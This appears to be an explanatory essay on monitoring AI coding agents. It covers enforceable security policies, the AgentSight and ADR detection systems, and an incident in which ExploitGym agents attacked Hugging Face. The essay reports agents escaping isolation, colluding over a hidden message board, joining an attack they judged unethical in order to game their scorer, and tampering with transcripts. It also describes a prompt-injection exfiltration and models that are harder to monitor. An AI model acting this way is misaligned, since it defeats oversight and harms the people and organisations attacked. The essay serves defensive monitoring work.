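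A false claim also doesn't prove that the agent lied. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, tells its judge to treat a claim as knowingly unsupported if it is about a check that never ran. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a broader category, overselling, which depends only on whether the agent's message would give a reader too favourable a picture. That category suits a process record better. In the hardware case, for instance, the false sentence was in an automatic summary, and the record wouldn't show what went wrong when the software produced it.

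### Rules that a monitor can enforce during a run

Some rules about events allow a monitor to stop a violation as it happens, while others don't. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out a limit for what he called execution monitoring, in which a mechanism watches the steps of a running program and ends it if it is about to break a policy. The mechanism knows what the program has done so far. It has no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that a policy has to meet three conditions before such a mechanism can enforce it:

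- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and they say that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce it with one piece of memory:

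```
at the start:           file_read = no
when a file is read:    file_read = yes
before a message:       if file_read = yes, stop the program
```

The signing machine's ban on outside connections after a read of the signing key has the same form.

Schneider's first example outside the class is information flow, the requirement that nobody can work out a secret from a program's visible behavior. Suppose a build script contacts the package registry immediately if a secret bit is 0 and after ten seconds if it is 1. In a single run, the monitor records one ordinary connection. The secret leaks because the connection would have come at a different time if the bit had been different, so detecting the leak requires comparing runs.

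The second example is availability, meaning that no process has to wait forever for a resource. However long a process has waited, it might get access in the next second, so no finite record proves a violation. A limit of, say, 60 seconds turns this into a safety property, because the record then shows when the wait became too long.

A monitor may still be unable to enforce a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) refines the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can refuse a connection, for example, but it can't keep the clock from reaching sixty seconds.

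Organisations can often replace an unenforceable policy with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. For example, a ban on messages after a file read prevents some leaks, though it also blocks the test runner's database login. Organisations can also turn some duties, such as "run the tests", into prohibitions. Bühler and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a broken prohibition at once, but can detect an agent's failure to do something only when the run ends. ActPlane's rule against committing before the tests pass is a prohibition that the kernel can check when the agent commits.

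Schneider's line between enforceable and unenforceable policies doesn't apply to "do what the operator intends" as it stands, because that policy depends on the instruction as well as the run. It becomes enforceable when somebody fixes the instruction and expresses it in terms of events, such as "delete nothing outside `build`". The rule still doesn't cover the part of the intention that nobody wrote down.

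### How many written instructions a monitor could check

Zheng and colleagues examined how much of this translation real projects would need. They collected the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects, as of 23 May 2026, and split them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies that require, forbid or restrict an agent's actions. The researchers sorted these policies by what a checker would have to observe.

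| What a checker would need | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or style, which can't be observed at system level | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| A single event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

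The remaining 1,127 policies are observable in principle, but only 26.4% of them contain everything a checker needs to know. Another 64.2% depend on the project. For example, a checker may have to find out which command "the full test suite" refers to. The last 9.4%, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval, depend on the current task. These come closest to the operator's intention, because the same update is allowed only if the developer has approved it.

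The 26.4% overstates what a process monitor could check, because it includes rules about file contents. According to the survey, 42% of those rules are complete as written. They make up roughly 220 of the 300 or so complete policies. The other 80 or so, about 6% of all the policies, concern events and need no further context. The figures describe instruction files in popular public projects. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

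An agent that has read the project can often supply the missing context. In the ActPlane study, an agent translated all 607 policies about single or multiple events into rules that the software accepted, at an average cost of under three cents. Acceptance shows only that a rule is well formed, so the rule may still not match what the developer intended.

### Single actions and long runs

OpenAI came to a related conclusion in July 2026 after limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. It found that judging one action at a time, as many safety controls do, no longer reveals what the model is working towards over the whole run. In its example, the model got around a security control through steps that could each look acceptable but together produced a result nobody would have approved.

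OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews runs in progress. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a user's restriction, it can pause the session and ask the user to look. OpenAI then replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that the missed cases were of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates, but says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce needless interruptions.

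Reviewing the whole run helps because a longer trace rules out more explanations. But different intentions can still produce identical traces, whether those traces cover one command or a week of events. OpenAI's monitor can detect a bypassed restriction only if its input includes what the user restricted, so it needs a record of prompts as well as processes.

### Restricting an agent without judging its intention

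Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intention in *ClawLess*. They assume that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and "will eventually be lured to become malicious" by the unchecked material they constantly read from the internet. ClawLess therefore restricts what an agent can do, regardless of its internal workings or goals.

An administrator specifies which permissions the agent has for each file, process and network connection. One permission, called Visible, lets the agent refer to a password without reading it, so that it can use a service but can't reveal the password. Scripts that the agent downloads run in a separate environment with no more rights than the agent itself. Permissions can also depend on earlier events:

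Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬ Write ∈ P(s, Agent)

Here f is a sensitive file, s is an outgoing connection and □ means "from then on". Once the agent has read the file, it may no longer send anything through the connection. This rule is almost the same as Schneider's example and has the same drawback.

A separate program checks whether a configuration satisfies the formal policies. This check can reveal a mistake, such as giving a downloaded script more rights than the agent, but it can't show that the policies match what the organisation wants. Lu and colleagues assume that the software and hardware that enforce the rules have no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no such products exist. They report no measurements of how well ClawLess stops attacks, how much it slows an agent or how much legitimate work it prevents.

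The paper assumes that every agent will turn malicious as a basis for design, and does not estimate how often this happens. The assumption is sensible where a mistake would do serious harm, since it protects equally well against misled and hostile agents. It works less well for actions that an agent needs for its job, because a fixed rule treats all five explanations of the missing build folder the same way. The rule either always allows the deletion, even when the agent is hiding its failures, or blocks a developer who only wants to start the build from scratch.

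The build folder case has a simple solution, because a monitor can also replace an action with a safer one. Schneider treats this as essentially the same as stopping the program. If the monitor moved the folder to a place the agent can't reach and kept it there for a week, the obedient agent could continue as before, and the developer or the auditor could recover the log in the other four cases. The monitor can't make a similar substitution for a message that has already left the machine.

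## Adding the agent's instructions and reasoning to the record

Keeping deleted folders for a week limits the damage from a bad deletion, but somebody still has to find out why it happened. The process record contains neither the developer's request nor the text that the model wrote before it ran `rm -rf build`. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor could store that text along with the request. An investigator could then tell apart some of the five explanations for the missing build folder.

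| Explanation | What the request would add | What the written reasoning might add |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | It asks for the deletion | Little |
| Misunderstanding | It asks the agent to "clean up the build" | The agent took this to mean "delete the folder" |
| Prompt injection | It doesn't mention the folder | The idea came from the library's text file |
| An operator with bad aims | It asks for the deletion | Little, unless the developer gave a reason |
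| An agent pursuing another goal | It asks for working tests | A plan to hide the failures, if the model wrote one down |

An agent obeying a legitimate request still looks the same as one obeying an operator with bad aims, because a developer who wants to destroy evidence can type the same request as one who wants a fresh build. The other three cases look different from each other, at least when the model's reasoning is complete and honest.

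### How AgentSight joins messages to processes

An agent usually contacts its model over an encrypted connection, so a monitor on the network can't read the messages. Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to read them on the agent's machine. Its eBPF programs attach to the functions that an encryption library such as OpenSSL uses to send and receive data, and capture outgoing messages before they are encrypted and incoming ones after they are decrypted.

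AgentSight then links the model's replies to system events by checking whether a process descends from the agent, whether an event follows a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the event's arguments match a file name, address or command in the reply. Suppose in the dependency update the model's reply arrived 200 milliseconds before the shell started, and the shell started the package manager immediately.

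| Process | Descends from the agent? | Within the time window? | Arguments in the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 4127 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package manager 4128 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install script 4135 | Yes | No | No |
| Test runner 4141 | Yes | No | Yes |

Only ancestry connects the install script to the agent, which suggests to an investigator that the script came from the package and not from the model. If the agent had waited for the developer to approve the command, even the shell would have started outside the time window, and only ancestry and arguments would have linked it to the agent. AgentSight would miss the 02:00 clean-up job because it discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.

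These links show which reply led to an action, but not whether the action suited the developer's request. AgentSight therefore sends the joined trace to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

In the main security test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden instruction presented as a build step made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, the Linux list of user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score, on the grounds that the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

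A process monitor could have recorded the file read and the connection, but any program may read `/etc/passwd`, and builds often contact outside servers. The combination looked wrong when compared with the developer's request. However, this is a single attack that the researchers planted themselves, and building software has no obvious need to send a list of accounts to a stranger. Zheng and colleagues give no false alarm rate, and a model told to look for attacks might also report them in harmless builds.

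AgentSight's slowdown of 0.4% to 4.9% doesn't include the price of the second model's analysis, which can run afterwards.

### Uber's two-stage review

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that Uber has run for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 machines and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Once an hour, a small program on each machine reads the files in which Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store their sessions. It collects:

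- the user's prompts
- the agent's written reasoning
- each tool call, with its arguments and result
- the installed packages and the settings of the servers that provide the agent's tools

Each run takes about 0.18 seconds. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a support ticket and an agent that then reads login keys and contacts a web server. Comparing these actions with the prompt shows that they don't match the user's request.

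ADR gets its record of the agent's actions from the agent's own files, whereas AgentSight gets its record from the kernel. ADR would therefore miss the install script in the dependency update, so an organisation would still need an endpoint monitor.

Two models review the sessions. In the tests, GPT-4o read every session and closed the 41% that looked clearly harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 examined the rest and could look up the source code of the tools involved, descriptions of known attacks and the company's policies.

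The tests used 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless. ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. Three existing detectors that Li and colleagues adapted for comparison caught between 8 and 17 attacks, with 30 to 40 false alarms each. Because the tests included only 42 attacks, ADR's true detection rate on such tasks could plausibly be between 52% and 79%. Its detection rate also varied a lot by type of attack.

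| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Getting control of the agent or making it run harmful actions | 13 of 19 |
| Abusing permissions | 1 of 5 |
| Getting around security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupting data or the agent's reasoning | 5 of 9 |
| Overloading or disrupting systems | 4 of 4 |

Having the prompt and the reasoning didn't help ADR much with permission abuse, though five cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The result is discouraging because permission abuse includes agents using access they already have for something they shouldn't, which is also hard to detect with a process monitor.

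The first model was supposed to pass anything doubtful to the second, but it closed some real attacks. When Li and colleagues sent every task directly to the second model, the share of attacks caught rose to about 80%, with two false alarms and a 29% increase in the cost per task. Removing the company's policies made almost no difference, probably because most of the attacks in the test were recognisable without them. The test therefore provides little evidence about actions that are harmful only because a company forbids them.

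### What zero false alarms in 260 tasks allows

A detector with a small false alarm rate can easily get through 260 harmless tasks without an error. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^260. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance is:

```
(1 − p)^260 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 0.0115
```

At 95% confidence, the false alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 1.15%. A system with 10,000 sessions a day would then produce 115 false alarms, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take an analyst more than nine hours. The true rate could also be close to zero, because the test is too small to distinguish between these rates.

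This calculation assumes that the harmless tasks resemble Uber's real sessions, but GPT-4 wrote some of those tasks as variations on existing ones. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, ADR caught all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms. The paper's abstract reports three false alarms out of 93 tasks, but only 55 of those tasks were harmless, so the false alarm rate is 5.5%. That rate would mean 550 false alarms a day at Uber if its sessions resembled AgentDojo's tasks.

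Results from Uber's own machines are more informative than either benchmark. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems, mostly exposed passwords and keys. Another 17% were correct detections of activity that wasn't malicious, and 49% were false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms largely to long, complicated sessions, such as an agent's analysis of a large codebase. They describe many of these alerts as cautious referrals, though analysts still had to read them.

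Half of the alerts were worth an analyst's time, which is a good result given how rare attacks are. But these shares don't give a false alarm rate without the total number of alerts, and the attacks ADR missed in production are unknown.

The 17% came mainly from Uber's security testers, whose job includes imitating attackers. Their prompts may have asked for exactly what the agent did. The activity was acceptable because of the testers' role in the company, which Li and colleagues want a future version to take into account.

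### Early alerts in the Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion in July 2026 shows what system logs can reveal and when the agents' own words are also needed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests their ability to exploit known software flaws, and had intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

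OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several alerts from its monitoring systems, two of them before the break-in of 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Signal | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Something in the research environment was scanning the network for services | Traced it to ExploitGym agents and advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An internal package server had failed under heavy agent activity | Found that someone had gained administrator control, and took the server offline |
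| 19 July | Accounts linked to the package server were making unusual requests | Began stopping the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had left online contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Investigating it, the responders discovered that the agents were using the package server as a message board. But they didn't treat this as a reason to stop the test, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July after repairs to the server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that about a month before the June alert, an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

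OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were looking at the same incident by comparing records, and they didn't need to know the agents' goals to do so. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and the address of OpenAI's package server had appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. A language model sorted the alerts, and a combination of related signals exposed the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK. Hugging Face then had agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This let investigators reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity.

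Ordinary process rules already cover many of the steps in the intrusion. Elastic matches these steps to its own products, including rules for a data-processing program that starts a shell and for processes that collect credentials. Because Elastic sells these rules and made the comparison after the intrusion, the comparison doesn't show that they would have caught it in time. The basic method still applies to attacks by agents, though, since a data-processing program has little reason to start a shell whether a person or an agent is running the attack.

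OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of many more of its agents. It claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and its report gives no false alarm rate.

OpenAI has also changed its procedure, which may matter as much as the new monitor. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, uncertainty about the June alert would have been a reason to stop the test, if the system had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines that look for privilege escalation and other suspicious behaviour, so it isn't relying on the agent's reasoning alone.

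### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The system logs contained some clues about the agents' aim. Elastic notes that benchmark names appeared in the agents' searches and other activity. The agents also downloaded private benchmark files, and the only customer content they reached was solutions to cybersecurity challenges. An investigator with this record would reasonably conclude that the agents were stealing the answers to their test. OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation and describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

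METR concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that marked the agents' work, and not by stealing answers. Its investigators had spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

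According to METR, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as proof of success. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got the codes. Knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them pass that check in a way that stolen answers wouldn't.

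The belief was wrong, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. A system log could show that the agents searched Hugging Face's files, but not that they did so because of a mistaken belief about their examiner. Agents with a different motive could have made the same downloads, so the investigators needed the agents' words to tell the motives apart.

The agents' reasoning is also evidence that they did not join the attack through an innocent misunderstanding. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat and partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

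Part of the explanation didn't depend on reading any agent's reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the incident.

METR describes the weaknesses of its account in detail. Its data lacked a small share of the relevant activity. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They also couldn't run experiments on the model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication and limited how much of the original reasoning METR could quote, although METR considers its conclusions sound. The conclusion about motive is still more credible than one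 based on downloads alone, because it is consistent with the agents already having a way to produce the codes.

### When the transcript is wrong or incomplete

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR read, agents had tampered with the record so that it showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they hoped to mislead the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different logs.

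This is a good reason to keep a process record alongside the transcript. If the transcript contains `runtests` and the kernel recorded a different program, an investigator can see that one of the two records is wrong. The comparison works only if the agent can't alter both. Axios reports that on 19 July, OpenAI's agents also read stored credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, so investigators can't assume that a separate monitor is safe.

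ADR depends on files that the agent's software writes under the developer's account. An agent that takes a harmful action could change or delete those files before the next hourly collection. ADR's sensor also has to be able to read each product's file format, so a home-made agent could go unrecorded. AgentSight avoids these problems by collecting messages as they pass through the encryption library, but it has to identify which library the agent uses. It can record only what the model's provider sends, and some providers send a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

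Even a complete transcript would contain only part of what the developer wanted. The developer may have agreed on something with a colleague in a meeting, or assumed that nobody needed to be told to keep the test log. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the developer wants the folder deleted, that is the agent's interpretation, not evidence of what the developer meant.

### Mistakes by the model that judges

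AgentSight, ADR and METR all used language models to read more text than people could. The results depend on how those models interpret their instructions. When METR had a model count the agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, the result was at least 20%, while earlier counts with looser criteria gave about 50%. The model that searched for actual tampering missed a known case, so its figure of 7% is probably too low.

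An attacker may try to influence the judging model directly. In AgentSight's test, the trace came from a session in which the agent had read a malicious web page and followed its instructions. If such a page also contained text addressed to a security analyst, the judging model might treat that text as an instruction too. Li and colleagues list attempts to influence ADR's models among the risks. They rerun their benchmarks before changing a model or prompt, which helps detect a decline in performance but can't cover every attack.

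Safety filters can also stop a judging model from analysing an attack. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion with commercial models, but their filters blocked the malicious code it needed to analyse. It used GLM 5.2 instead, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. An organisation that plans to rely on a model during an intrusion should therefore test it beforehand on realistic attack records.

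### How far to trust written reasoning

The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote with unusual frankness about cheating and deceiving the scorer, and METR found that they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. One agent wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts. METR suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on models' reasoning may have contributed to this frankness, but isn't sure.

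OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on agents stating bad plans in their reasoning could therefore become less effective as models change.

A model may also write a plausible explanation that leaves out what made it choose an action, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. If the agent deletes the build folder and writes that it wants a clean start, that could be true, or the failing tests in the log could have influenced the choice. The explanation is evidence, but an investigator should check it against what the agent did next, since an agent that wanted a clean start would normally rebuild the project.

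Finding a suspicious sentence in an agent's reasoning is stronger evidence than finding none. If the agent writes that it plans to hide failing tests and then deletes the test log, there is good reason to suspect concealment. The agent could also be concealing failures if it deletes the log after writing only that it wants a clean start. A company therefore shouldn't let an agent's harmless explanation cancel an alert about a serious action, such as reading a private key and contacting an unknown server.

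### The privacy cost of recording prompts

A process record reveals much of what a developer does in a day, but prompts reveal more. People may include customer data, unpublished code, complaints about colleagues or questions about their health. AgentSight can read everything that passes between the agent and its model, including material unrelated to security.

Prompts also contain secrets. ADR found hundreds of cases in which passwords, keys and other credentials had left Uber's network through agent sessions. A central store of those sessions would hold the same credentials unless the company removed them, and anyone who broke in could collect them. Sending sessions to an outside company's model for review would give that company access to them as well.

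Uber removes secrets automatically where it can, encrypts the data in transit and limits access to security staff. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before it went into use. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, which helps with investigations that begin long after an attack but also means that careless prompts stay on file that long.

Matching text patterns can catch some sensitive information before a prompt leaves the machine. Uber added such a check because ADR often discovered exposed credentials only after they had been sent. The check looks for text that resembles a password or key and can block the prompt. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. It uses no language model, so the prompt doesn't have to be sent elsewhere for review. But it can't recognise a confidential business plan or a remark about someone's illness, because these have no fixed pattern.

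An organisation could also leave prompts on the developer's machine and collect them only when a process rule raises an alert. Analysts would then read far fewer private conversations. However, they would miss attacks that trigger no process rule, and an agent could delete its files before anyone collected them. A protected local store that the agent's account can't change would reduce the risk of deletion, but the organisation would have to maintain it on every machine.
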